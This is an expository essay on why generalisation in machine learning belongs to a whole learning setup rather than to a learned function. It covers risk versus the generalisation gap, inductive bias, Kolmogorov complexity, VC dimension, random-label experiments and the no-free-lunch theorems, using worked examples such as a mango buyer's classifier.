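# Why generalisation belongs to a learning setup: learner bias and task structure

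## What a learner, a task and generalisation are

In machine learning, generalisation is the step from a set of examples to cases outside it. A program receives inputs with their correct outputs, such as photographs labelled with the animal in each, and returns a function, which is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. The function sometimes labels new photographs well and sometimes fails badly, even when it labelled all of the original examples correctly. Much of learning theory is about the reasons for that difference.

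A prominent explanation of why neural networks generalise appeals to simplicity. Zach Furman gave a version of it in an early 2026 comment under his LessWrong post *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026). A reader had described generalisation as a property of the function that a network computes. Furman replied that it is a property of a learning setup, which consists of a learner, a way of drawing its training data, and the task that supplies the test. He said that good performance on real-world tasks requires the learner to have a simplicity bias and real-world tasks to tend to have simple solutions, and that "neither alone is enough." Another commenter put the condition more precisely, saying that neural networks have the same specific bias as the world. Furman granted that the tendency of real-world tasks to have simple solutions still needs an explanation, since it is a fact about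 the world and not about networks.

The claim is plausible, but researchers use several of its words in more than one sense, which causes some of the disagreement about it.

### Learner, task and error

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026), Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain the standard framework with an example about mangoes, adapted from one about papayas in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). A buyer wants to know whether a mango is good before paying for it. She records its colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and its softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Every mango is then a point in a square, and any function that sorts mangoes into good and not good marks out part of the square as good.

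The training sample $S = ((x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m))$ is the list of $m$ mangoes she has already tasted, each with its label. A learner $A$ is a procedure that takes a sample and returns a function, $h = A(S)$. For a neural network, the learner includes the architecture (how the units connect), the initialisation (the weights at the start) and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights to reduce error on the sample). Changing any of these gives a different learner, which may return a different function from the same sample.

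A task is a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and their correct outputs. For mangoes, it gives how often each combination of colour and softness occurs and how likely such a mango is to be good. If colour and softness determine whether a mango is good, a target function $f$ gives the correct label for every input. If two mangoes can look and feel alike yet taste different, no function is always right, and the best strategy is to guess the more likely label for each input. The learner has access only to $S$, not to $\mathcal{D}$ or $f$.

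The risk of a function is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the task:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) = \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,h(X)\neq Y\,].$$

Its training error is the share of the sample that it mislabels:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{\,i : h(x_i)\neq y_i\,\}|}{m}.$$

A function $h$ that gets 3 of 50 tasted mangoes wrong has a training error $L_S(h)$ of 0.06. The generalisation gap, $|L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h)|$, is the absolute difference between this training error and the function's expected error $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$ on mangoes drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

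Nobody can calculate risk directly, because that would require the whole distribution. Instead, people estimate it with the test error, which is the error on labelled examples held back from training. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) objects to the common definition of the gap as test error minus training error, because it hides the noise of a finite test set, the effect of using the same test set repeatedly, and any shift in the distribution. From noise alone, a function with a risk of 0.10 will quite commonly have a test error of 0.07 or 0.13 on a hundred mangoes.

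All of this assumes that the training examples and the later test cases are independent draws from the same $\mathcal{D}$. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. A buyer who learned on Groningen's mangoes and then shops where the growers favour another variety violates this assumption, and she may learn very little from her training error about how well she will do there. How the data are drawn therefore counts as a separate part of the learning setup.

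### Two meanings of "generalises well"

When writers say that a learner generalises well, some mean that the gap is small and others mean that the risk is low. The term "generalization error" is also used in both senses. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use it as a name for risk, whereas Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, give it as another name for the gap.

A function that ignores its input shows how much the two meanings differ. Suppose that mangoes spread evenly over the square and that the good region covers exactly half of it. The constant function that labels every mango "not good" has a risk of 0.5. In a sample of a hundred mangoes, about half will be good, so its training error will also be close to 0.5, usually within five or ten percentage points. The gap is therefore small, and it shrinks further as the sample grows. This function generalises very well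 in the sense of having a small gap, but it is no more accurate than a coin toss. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) observes that an untrained neural network also has a small gap, although its error on new examples can be very large.

Neither the constant function nor the untrained network depends on the sample, so on average each one's training error equals its risk. This equality is no longer guaranteed when a learner uses the sample to choose the function.

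Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an extreme case of that trouble, a learner that memorises. It returns a function that repeats the recorded label for any input identical to one in the sample and answers "not good" for everything else. The function has zero training error, but it answers "good" at only finitely many points, which together have no area, so in the half-and-half market it mislabels half of all new mangoes. The memorising function and the constant function have the same risk, 0.5, and are equally useless to a buyer, even though the memorising function has a gap of 0.5 and the constant function has a gap near zero. The gap measures how badly the training error would have misled her about the risk.

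A function can also be useful when its gap is large. A function that fits the sample with zero error is said to interpolate it, and its gap equals its risk. Suppose one mango in ten, at every colour and softness, goes against the rule. No function can then have a risk below 0.1, so, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, any interpolating function must have a gap of at least 0.1, however large the sample. An interpolating function with a risk of 0.12 would be close to the best possible, but its gap would also be 0.12, while the constant function's gap would still be near zero.

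Furman's claim is about low risk, because it concerns functions that perform well on real tasks. Classical learning theory mostly bounds the gap, which guarantees low risk only if the training error is also low. Even careful writers switch between the two meanings. Sterkenburg and colleagues define good generalisation as a small gap in one footnote, and in another they explain the small gap as good training error and good risk.

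### Inductive bias

If we divide each side of the mango square into ten and treat all mangoes in a cell as alike, there are $2^{100}$ ways to label the hundred cells. After the buyer has tasted mangoes from twenty different cells, $2^{80}$ labellings still fit the results. These labellings differ on the other eighty cells, and nothing in the sample favours one labelling over another.

Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, called the set of generalisations consistent with the training examples the version space, and argued that a learner needs a bias to choose within it. He defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples. Without a bias, a learner could only repeat the labels in its sample. Bias in this sense is now usually called inductive bias. Mitchell's argument is mathematically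 related to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner beats chance on unseen inputs when performance is averaged uniformly over all target functions.

Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs a bias, but not that having one helps. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review that discusses his paper, notes that the version space will contain at least one generalisation that gets every new case wrong. On the grid, this is the labelling that matches the twenty tasted cells and reverses the truth in the remaining eighty. A learner that favours this labelling has an inductive bias in Mitchell's sense, but would do worse on the new cells than random guessing.

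A bias can be a restriction bias, which excludes some functions from consideration, or a preference bias, which ranks functions that fit the data equally well. An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book describes a learner with both. It considers only functions whose good region is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, which is a restriction. Many such rectangles may fit the same sample, and the learner returns the smallest one that encloses all the good mangoes, which is a preference. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that any learner that minimises training error involves the same two choices: which functions to consider, and how to break ties among those with equally low training error.

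The two kinds of bias fail differently. Suppose the good mangoes form two separate patches, one firm and green, the other soft and brown. The rectangle learner cannot represent that, however many mangoes it tastes. A learner that merely favours rectangles would return one as long as it fit the sample, and would switch to two patches when no single rectangle did. But if the true region is a rectangle, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David can prove that a large enough sample will very probably give the restricted learner a low risk, and such a proof is harder to get for a learner that can represent anything.

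A preference can also do more than break ties. In structural risk minimisation, a method due to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, the learner minimises the sum of the training error and a penalty that grows with the richness of the function's class. Such a learner will accept errors on a few tasted mangoes if this lets it use a simpler class whose lower penalty outweighs the added error.

For large neural networks, the interesting biases seem to be preferences. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls them soft inductive biases and argues that they let a very flexible learner avoid overfitting, which means fitting the sample at the expense of new cases. One example is translation equivariance, where shifting an image shifts the network's internal response by the same amount. A designer can impose this as a hard constraint or only encourage it. *You Can't Fight in Here!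 This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models and linguistics, likewise holds that the hard limits on what a large network can represent matter less than the soft constraints within those limits. Two of the critics, Rawski and Heinz, had objected that every learner has a hard limit because it can only consider computable functions. The reply accepts this but calls it trivial. That seems right, because a limit that all learners share cannot explain why one does better than another.

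Furman's simplicity bias is also a preference, because a learner with this inductive bias favours functions with short descriptions but can still return functions with long ones.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

If "simple" meant only "easy for a neural network", the statement that real tasks have simple solutions would be close to circular. Furman acknowledges this. He says the half of his claim that concerns tasks needs a notion of simplicity that does not refer to any network, and he suggests Kolmogorov complexity.

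Consider two strings, each a million bits long. One consists of 01 written half a million times. The other records a million tosses of a fair coin. The words "write 01 half a million times" are enough to rebuild the repetitive string exactly. For the coin tosses there is almost certainly no description much shorter than the record itself. The description length of an object is the length of a text from which one can rebuild it, in some fixed language. Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, takes computer programs as the language and counts only the shortest one that works:

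$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $U$ is a universal computer, one that can simulate any other given the right instructions. The value of $K$ depends on the choice of $U$.

Most strings, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a thousand of the $2^n$ strings of length $n$ have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

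The same measure applies to functions, because a function's outputs, listed in a fixed order, form a string. If we refine the mango grid to a thousand cells a side, the full list of labels takes a million bits. If the good region is a rectangle, 38 bits are enough to identify it, because the grid contains about 250 billion rectangles. A short program that works for all of them can turn those 38 bits back into the full list. A task whose target function is a rectangle therefore has a great deal of task structure, meaning regularities that allow a description far shorter than the list of values.

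We can use $K$ to define a perfect simplicity bias. The blog post *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions* describes an ideal learner for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The learner would work out $K$ for every function from images to digits, discard those that mislabel any training example, and return the remaining function with the lowest $K$. According to the post, simple functions have an advantage over complex ones provided that the real data have a simple underlying description. This condition is the half of Furman's claim that concerns tasks.

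Nobody can build that learner, since no program computes $K$ for every string. If one did, a slightly longer program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose $K$ is above some threshold far larger than the searching program's own length. But $K$ for that string could be no larger than the length of the program that printed it, which contradicts its being above the threshold.

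Experimenters therefore use computable substitutes, often compressors of the Lempel-Ziv family. Such a compressor reads a string from left to right and replaces any repeated stretch with a pointer to the earlier copy. The repetitive string shrinks to 0, then 1, then an instruction to keep copying from two places back, while the coin tosses hardly shrink. The length of the compressed string, plus that of a program to unpack it, is an upper limit on $K$, but the true value can be much lower. For example, the binary digits of π contain no repetition that a Lempel-Ziv compressor can use, although a short program can print any number of them.

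In the comments on *Why neural networks generalise*, an Alignment Forum post, one of the researchers involved defends substituting tractable complexity measures for the ideal one. The researcher writes that most complexity measures give roughly similar relative values for most objects, so a result that holds for several tractable measures probably holds for the ideal one as well. The researcher presents this as an assumption. It is reasonable when the structure is repetition, but weaker for functions whose short program, like the program for π, produces output without repetition.

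## Why a function alone neither generalises nor fails to

Furman corrects his reader by saying that generalisation belongs to a learning setup, not to a function. We can check this using the definitions of risk and gap. Risk depends on both a function and a task, and the gap depends on those two and a sample. Whether anyone should have expected a gap depends on how the learner picked the function.

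### One function, several risks

Suppose a function answers "yes" to pictures of even digits and "no" to pictures of odd ones, never misreads a digit, and sees all ten digits equally often. If the task is to say whether a digit is even, the function's risk is 0. If the task is to say whether a digit is 5 or more, the same function on the same pictures is right only about 1, 3, 6 and 8, so its risk is 0.6, which is worse than tossing a coin.

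Changing the mix of inputs can also change the risk, even if the labelling rule stays the same. Suppose a buyer's function is right about every mango with a softness below 0.7 and wrong about all the others. Its risk is 0.02 in a market where 2% of the mangoes have a softness of 0.7 or more, and 0.6 in a market where 60% do.

This point extends to all tasks with two labels. If we reverse every correct label, a function with risk $r$ on the old task has risk $1-r$ on the new one. Any function that beats chance on one task therefore does worse than chance on the reversed task, and we couldn't tell which result is "its" performance by studying the function alone.

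### How selection creates a gap

Now fix the task as well, and suppose that someone wrote the function $h$ down before seeing any data. As with the constant function, its training error equals its risk on average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be in a sample of $m$ examples:

$$\Pr\big[\,|L_S(h)-L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

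With a thousand examples, the chance that the training error is off by 0.05 or more is at most 1.4%. The inequality does not depend on what $h$ is like, so it holds for a lookup table of random answers as well as for a straight line.

It stops holding when the data influence which function we look at. Suppose we label 20 inputs by flipping a fair coin for each, and will label all future inputs the same way. No function can predict a fair coin flip, so every function has a risk of exactly 0.5 on fresh labels. A function fixed in advance will match 10 of the 20 labels on average, and will match 17 or more only about once in 780 tries.

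Now suppose a computer generates 1,000 guessing functions, each with its own random answers, and keeps the one that matches the most labels. The best function matches 17 of the 20 labels in about 54% of runs, 16 in 27%, and 18 or more in 18%. A score of 17 gives a training error of 0.15, but the risk is still 0.5, so the gap is 0.35.

The winning function is not special. We could have fixed the same function in advance, and if it had matched 17 labels by luck, its gap on that sample would also have been 0.35. But if we repeat both procedures many times with new coin flips, the function fixed in advance matches 10 labels on average, while the best of a thousand, chosen again each time, matches almost 17. The gap is systematic only in the second procedure, because the selection causes it.

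Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) state this in general form in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*. Every function has an error region, the set of cases it gets wrong. The share of the sample that falls in this region is a fair estimate of the risk if the region was fixed before sampling, but it can be very inaccurate if the sample determined the region.

### The random-label experiment

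A neural network selects from far more than a thousand functions, so we might expect its training error to be no guide to its risk. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how far this selection can lower training error. They trained standard image-recognition networks twice each, once on the original data and once on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. They used the same architecture, optimiser and optimiser settings for both runs.

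They used two collections of photographs. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, so guessing is right 0.1% of the time. The table gives their results, in per cent, without explicit regularisation such as a penalty on large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the images.

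| Network and data | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three plain layers, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

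Each row keeps the learner the same and changes the labels. The small Inception network fits both sets of labels perfectly, but its test accuracy falls from 86% to chance. Its ability to fit any labels is therefore compatible with both good and chance-level test accuracy. The first three rows keep the true labels and change the learner. All three networks fit the training images perfectly, but their test accuracy ranges from 52% to 86%. Perfect training accuracy does not determine the risk, and neither does the network or the data alone.

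Further results make it hard to dismiss the random-label experiment as an anomaly. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones by only a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks learned whatever signal was left and memorised the rest. Switching regularisation back on raised the small Inception network's test accuracy to 89%, a small gain compared with the 76-point gap between training on true and random labels.

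A decade later, these findings are no longer shocking, and they are not limited to neural networks. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the MNIST digits exactly by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per training image, and got a test error of only 1.2%. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that none of this contradicts classical learning theory. Its theorems guarantee a small gap between training and test error under certain conditions. These networks don't meet those conditions, but a learner can do well without the guarantee.

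The explanation for generalisation in deep learning remains open in 2026, and *Memorization in image classification* (2026) still describes it as a central puzzle of the field. The paper reports that networks which have perfectly memorised the same random labels differ substantially on images outside the training set. This is consistent with the mango grid, where a sample leaves a huge number of labellings possible. Networks trained on true labels tend to learn a function that fits the training set and also labels new images well, and why they do is a question about their inductive bias.

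### Capacity is a property of classes

Classical theory accounts for selection by considering all the functions the learner could have selected. In the simplest case, the learner picks from $N$ functions listed before anyone sees the data. The chance that at least one function's training error differs from its risk by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is at most $2Ne^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$ for $m$ labels. If we accept a 5% chance of failure, then with 1,000 functions and twenty labels, $\varepsilon$ is 0.51. A training error of 0.15 is therefore compatible with any risk up to 0.66, a range that includes the true value of 0.5. With 2,000 labels, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.05.

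Most useful classes are infinite, so the theory replaces $N$ with a measure of capacity, roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. For tasks with two labels, the standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The class of all labellings of the hundred-cell mango grid has a VC dimension of 100, whereas rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have a VC dimension of 4, however fine the grid. The central theorem is that a class has finite capacity if and only if a large enough sample will, with high probability, bring the training error close to the risk for every function in the class at once, whatever the task.

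A single function has no capacity of its own, because every function belongs to many classes. A rectangle belongs to the class that contains only itself, whose VC dimension is 0, and also to the class of all regions of the square, whose VC dimension is infinite. Two learners might return this rectangle from the same sample, even though one can return only rectangles and the other can return any region. The rectangle's risk is the same in both cases, but the theorem provides a guarantee only for the learner restricted to rectangles.

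A class of simple functions can have high capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a well-known example of Vapnik's, the family of curves $\sin(ax)$, which has a single adjustable number, $a$. If each curve labels an input $x$ "good" when $\sin(ax)$ is positive and "not good" when it is negative, the family has infinite VC dimension.

Suppose we want the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 to be labelled good, not good and good. Setting $a = 101\pi$ produces these labels, since $\sin(10.1\pi)$ is positive, $\sin(1.01\pi)$ is negative and $\sin(0.101\pi)$ is positive. For other labels, we change the digits of $a/\pi$. The last digit is always 1. The digits before it, read from right to left, give the label of each input in turn, with 0 for "good" and 1 for "not good". The same method works for a thousand inputs, using a number with a thousand and one digits, so the single parameter can hold a lookup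 table of any length.

The thousand guessing functions from the coin example, by contrast, are about as patternless as functions can be, but their class has a VC dimension of at most 9, because labelling ten inputs in every possible way would take 1,024 functions. The guarantee applies to this class as it would to a class of a thousand rectangles.

Some bounds do treat individual functions differently. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* recommends bounds that use a prior, a set of weights $P(h)$ that add up to at most 1 over all the functions in the class. In the formula for a list of functions, $1/P(h)$ replaces $N$, so a function with a large weight gets a tighter bound. The class can therefore be enormous, as long as the learner tends to return functions with large weights. This approach suits neural networks better than counting parameters does.

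But we have to choose the weights without looking at the sample. Suppose we give the winning guessing function a weight of one half only after seeing that it won. The formula then puts its risk at no more than 0.48, which is false. If we had given it that weight before the coin flips, the calculation would have been legitimate, and a score of 17 would have been rare bad luck. The function and the sample are the same in both cases, so the bound cannot be a fact about them alone.

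Another classical approach uses uniform stability, a property of the learner. A learner is uniformly stable if removing any one example from any sample barely changes the returned function's error on any case. This guarantees a small expected gap, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that the definition favours no particular form of hypothesis. But a network that can memorise random labels is not uniformly stable. If we remove a randomly labelled image from the training set, the network cannot recover its label, and with ten classes it will be wrong nine times in ten. Zhang and colleagues also note that uniform stability takes no account of how the data are labelled, so it could not distinguish their two runs anyway.

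### What the sample and the function leave open

Many researchers have hoped to find a quantity, computable from a trained network and its training data, that would show how large the generalisation gap is. Candidates include the size of the weights and how sharply the training error rises when the weights change. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 networks. Some looked promising and others failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) then examined 24 measures under stricter conditions. Most of them correctly predicted the effect of changing the size of the training set, but each of the 24 always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental condition.

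Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that designing better measures would not remove the problem. They consider estimators, which are rules that estimate the risk from only the sample and the learned function. When the class of functions is rich compared with the sample, no estimator is close to the true risk for every learner and every task. A bound that was close in every case would provide such an estimator, so no such bound exists either.

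The mango grid shows why. Suppose all hundred cells are equally common and the class contains every labelling. The buyer has tasted fifty mangoes, so at least fifty cells remain untasted, and a learner has returned a labelling $h$ that fits everything she tasted. If $h$ is the true labelling, its risk is 0. If the learner filled in the untasted cells at random, $h$ is probably wrong on about half of them, and its risk is about 0.25 or higher. The estimator receives the same $h$ and the same sample in both cases, so it must return the same number, which will be off by about 1/8 or more in one of them.

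The theorem makes this precise for any class with a large VC dimension $d$ and any sample of $n \le d/2$ examples. No estimator can come within

$$\frac{d-n}{4d}$$

of the risk, apart from a term that vanishes as $d$ grows, with a probability noticeably above one half for every learner and every task that the class can fit. At $n = d/2$ the expression equals 1/8, and for smaller samples it is larger. The failures are also common. If an estimator is accurate at least half the time for learners that happen to favour the true function, then it must fail in roughly half of all pairings of a task with a learner that fits its sample.

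This result concerns what holds across all learners and tasks, and it does not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on particular photographs. Gastpar and colleagues believe their theorem covers many published bounds for neural networks, including several based on the size of the weights, but they acknowledge that other researchers disagree about which bounds it covers and whether a bound needs to be tight everywhere.

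If the estimator is given the learner as well as the function, it can sometimes be accurate. For a learner that always returns the same function, the training error is an excellent estimate of the error on new data. But such a learner learns nothing, and Gastpar and colleagues prove that there is a trade-off between learning and estimation. When a class is too rich for any learner to do well on all of its tasks, a learner that does well on a suitable subset of the tasks cannot have an estimator that is accurate on all of them, even one with a complete description of the learner.

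The main example uses parity functions. A parity function takes a string of bits, adds up the bits at certain chosen positions and outputs whether the total is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so each has a risk of 0 on its own task and 0.5 on the task of any other. Suppose a learner has a preferred set of parity functions and returns one of them whenever it fits the sample. If the true function is in that set, the learner may find it. If the true function is a different parity function that happens to agree with a member of the set on the sample, the learner still returns that member. The sample and the output are identical in both cases, but the risk is 0 if the returned function is the true one and 0.5 if it is not.

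For deterministic learners of this kind and samples of at least six strings, Gastpar and colleagues show that every estimator misses the risk by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.32 on some task. The preference that lets the learner succeed on some tasks also makes its successes hard to tell from its failures. Gastpar and colleagues point out that neural networks can represent parity functions and that some can provably learn them, so the result is relevant to at least some networks, even if parity functions seem to have little to do with photographs.

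Feldman and colleagues found an even simpler case, which extends the coin-flip example. In it, 1,025 forecasters each make ten yes-or-no forecasts. One of them, whom nobody can identify beforehand, is always right, and the others flip coins. We choose the forecaster with the best record and break ties by taking the first on the list. With a probability of about 0.37, exactly one coin-flipper also has a perfect record. Our choice is then equally likely to have a true accuracy of 1 or 0.5, and no calculation from the records can show which, even though we know exactly how we chose.

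Feldman and colleagues also prove a positive result for a learner that combines a general rule with a list of exceptions. A buyer might label mangoes by a rectangle and memorise every tasted mango that the rectangle gets wrong, so that her training error is always zero. She can still estimate her risk by counting the mangoes that the rectangle mislabelled and that appeared only once in her sample, then dividing by the size of the sample. This works because exceptions that have turned up only once indicate how many she has yet to meet. The estimate becomes accurate on every task as the sample grows, provided that the general rule comes from a class of limited VC dimension. To make this count, she must know which mangoes the rectangle mislabelled, and nobody can recover that from the finished function's answers on the sample, which are all correct.

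In practice, people avoid this difficulty by testing on fresh examples. Gastpar and colleagues accept that this works, but they think it measures performance after the fact and gives little insight into why a learner succeeds. For a bound that is tight in advance, they recommend stating either the tasks where it is meant to be tight or an assumption about the learner that rules out the trade-off.

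### Calling an algorithm general

Researchers who look inside trained networks often describe what they find as a general algorithm. It would be pedantic to object, since a network that has learned to add is different from one that has stored a table of sums. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports an experiment in which two-layer networks were trained with heavy label noise on modular arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. The networks memorised the wrong labels faster than they learned the clean ones. Even with 80% label noise, Liu and Lu could extract a structure from the network that gave nearly perfect test accuracy. It seems natural to say that this structure generalises but not the memorised part.

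That is reasonable shorthand for saying that the structure has low risk over an intended range of tasks, in this case correct answers for all pairs of numbers, however often each pair comes up. The test must have used correct answers, because no function could score nearly so well against fresh labels with the same amount of random noise. If we changed the task from addition to subtraction, a structure that adds perfectly would be wrong on almost every pair. With remainders after division by 97, for example, adding and subtracting give the same result only when the second number is 0, about one pair in a hundred.

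The shorthand also leaves out the learner. An engineer could write a program that adds correctly, and it would compute the same function with the same risk of 0 without having generalised from any examples.

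## Why no learner does well on every task

An engineer who writes an adding program knows that the task is addition, but a learner starts from a sample, and many functions fit any sample. The no-free-lunch theorems, which vary in their assumptions, show that without a bias the sample does little to determine which function is correct. Some people conclude from them that every learner needs a bias, and others that all learning algorithms are equally good.

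### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland give a version in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that needs only counting. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and we observe the correct outputs for $m$ of the inputs. A function that fits must agree with us at those $m$ inputs, but it can take any of $k$ values at each of the others. The number of functions that fit is therefore

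$$k^{\,n-m}.$$

Now let $x'$ be an unseen input and $y'$ a possible output. Fixing the value at $x'$ leaves $n-m-1$ inputs free, so exactly $k^{\,n-m-1}$ of the functions that fit give $y'$ at $x'$. This number is the same for every $y'$, so any prediction a learner makes at $x'$ is right for one in $k$ of the functions that fit.

A learner sees the same sample whichever of the fitting functions is the true one, so it gives the same answer. If we give all the fitting functions equal weight, every learner has an average error of $1-1/k$ on the unseen inputs, the same as random guessing.

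After the buyer has tasted twenty cells of the mango grid, $2^{80}$ labellings still fit the results. Any way of filling in the other eighty cells gets sixty or more of them right for about four in a million of these labellings, and sixty or more wrong for exactly the same number.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe the same balance when predictions come one at a time. Someone guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history. This is true of both "expect the same as yesterday" and "expect the opposite of yesterday".

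### Choosing among small classes

Classical learning theory recommends choosing from a small class of functions to keep the generalisation gap small. Ebtekar and colleagues use an example in arithmetic modulo 19 to show what this advice leaves open. The inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 18, and we replace every result by its remainder after division by 19. We observe that a function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we want to know where it maps 0.

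There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and each of the 19 possible answers has $19^{15}$ of them behind it. Most people would guess $f_1(x)=x$, which sends 0 to 0. But the function

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

also fits, because the product is zero at each of the three observed inputs. At 0 the product is $-352$, which is 9 modulo 19, so $f_2$ sends 0 to 9.

Restricting the class to polynomials of degree three or less does not rule out $f_2$. There are $19^4 = 130{,}321$ such polynomials, and the ones that fit are $x + c\,(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ for the 19 possible values of $c$. At 0 these equal $9c$, which takes each of the 19 possible values exactly once. We have therefore discarded nearly all of the 288 quintillion functions but know no more about the value at 0 than before.

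The straight lines $a_1x+a_0$ form a much smaller class of 361 functions, of which only $f_1$ fits. The functions $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$ also form a class of 361, of which only $f_2$ fits. $f_1$ and $f_2$ agree only at 4, 8 and 11. If $f_1$ is the target, a learner restricted to lines gets all sixteen unseen inputs right, and a learner restricted to the second class gets them all wrong. If $f_2$ is the target, the results are reversed.

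The bound for a list of functions depends only on the length of the list, so it gives both classes the same limit on the gap between training error and risk. If $f_1$ is the target, no function in the second class matches it at more than three inputs, so with a larger sample, a learner using that class would have high training error and high risk. The high training error would show that the class was a bad choice, but the bound doesn't help in choosing a good one beforehand.

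We took the first two terms of the second class from a function built to fit the data. Anyone who chose the class this way could not rely on the guarantee, which requires choosing the class before seeing the data, but somebody could have chosen the same class in advance. The polynomials of degree three or less divide into 361 such classes, one for each choice of the first two coefficients, and each class has 361 members. The lines are the class in which both coefficients are zero. Nineteen of the classes contain a function that fits our observations, and those nineteen functions take nineteen different values at 0. We favour the lines because of a preference we had before seeing any data, since the classes are all the same size and size gives no reason to favour one over another.

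That preference isn't a safe general rule either. The function that rounds its input down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, but a non-constant polynomial of degree three or less matches it at no more than six of the nineteen inputs. The constant polynomial 0 matches it at ten.

More refined measures of capacity have the same limitation. If we reverse the labels of any fixed set of cells in every function in the class of rectangles on the mango grid, the new class can contain complicated patterns, but its VC dimension is still 4. This is because different labellings of a set of inputs remain different after the reversal, so the number of ways the class can label that set doesn't change.

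### Wolpert, Schaffer and the worst case

David Wolpert's theorems of 1996 gave the family its name. Cullen Schaffer had published a version in 1994 as a "conservation law" for generalisation performance, citing earlier work by Wolpert. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that both versions allow the labels to be partly random, so a task specifies the probability that each kind of mango is good. The theorems average over all tasks by giving equal weight to every value of this probability from 0 to 1, separately for each input. The inputs can come from any distribution, and error is the share of wrong labels on inputs outside the sample. Every learner then has an expected error of exactly 1/2, though this result can fail if mistakes are scored in other ways. Wolpert's framework is more general because it also allows the learner and the function it returns to be random.

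Cross-validation is a standard way of choosing among learning algorithms. It holds back part of the sample, trains each algorithm on the rest, and picks the one with the fewest errors on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation does the same but picks the one with the most errors. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that each is a rule that takes a sample and returns a function. The no free lunch theorem therefore applies to both, and anti-cross-validation's wins over cross-validation balance its losses when both are weighted by size. He admits that it is hard to construct a task on which anti-cross-validation wins, and that no scientist would use it. He infers that scientists share an assumption about the world that favours cross-validation, and that nobody has yet written this assumption down.

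The version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook has a weaker conclusion and needs a weaker assumption. It counts errors on all inputs, including those in the sample, and it doesn't average over tasks. For any learner and any sample size up to half the number of inputs, there is a task on which the learner's expected risk is at least 1/4, although another learner would have a risk of 0 on the same task.

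The 1/4 follows from the counting argument. Suppose all hundred mango cells are equally common and the buyer has tasted at most fifty. At least half the cells are untasted, and her average error on those over all labellings is 1/2, so her average risk is at least 1/4. Her risk must therefore be at least 1/4 on at least one labelling. A learner that favoured this labelling from the start would make no errors on it. This proof also uses a uniform average over labellings, but it doesn't assume that the world draws its tasks uniformly.

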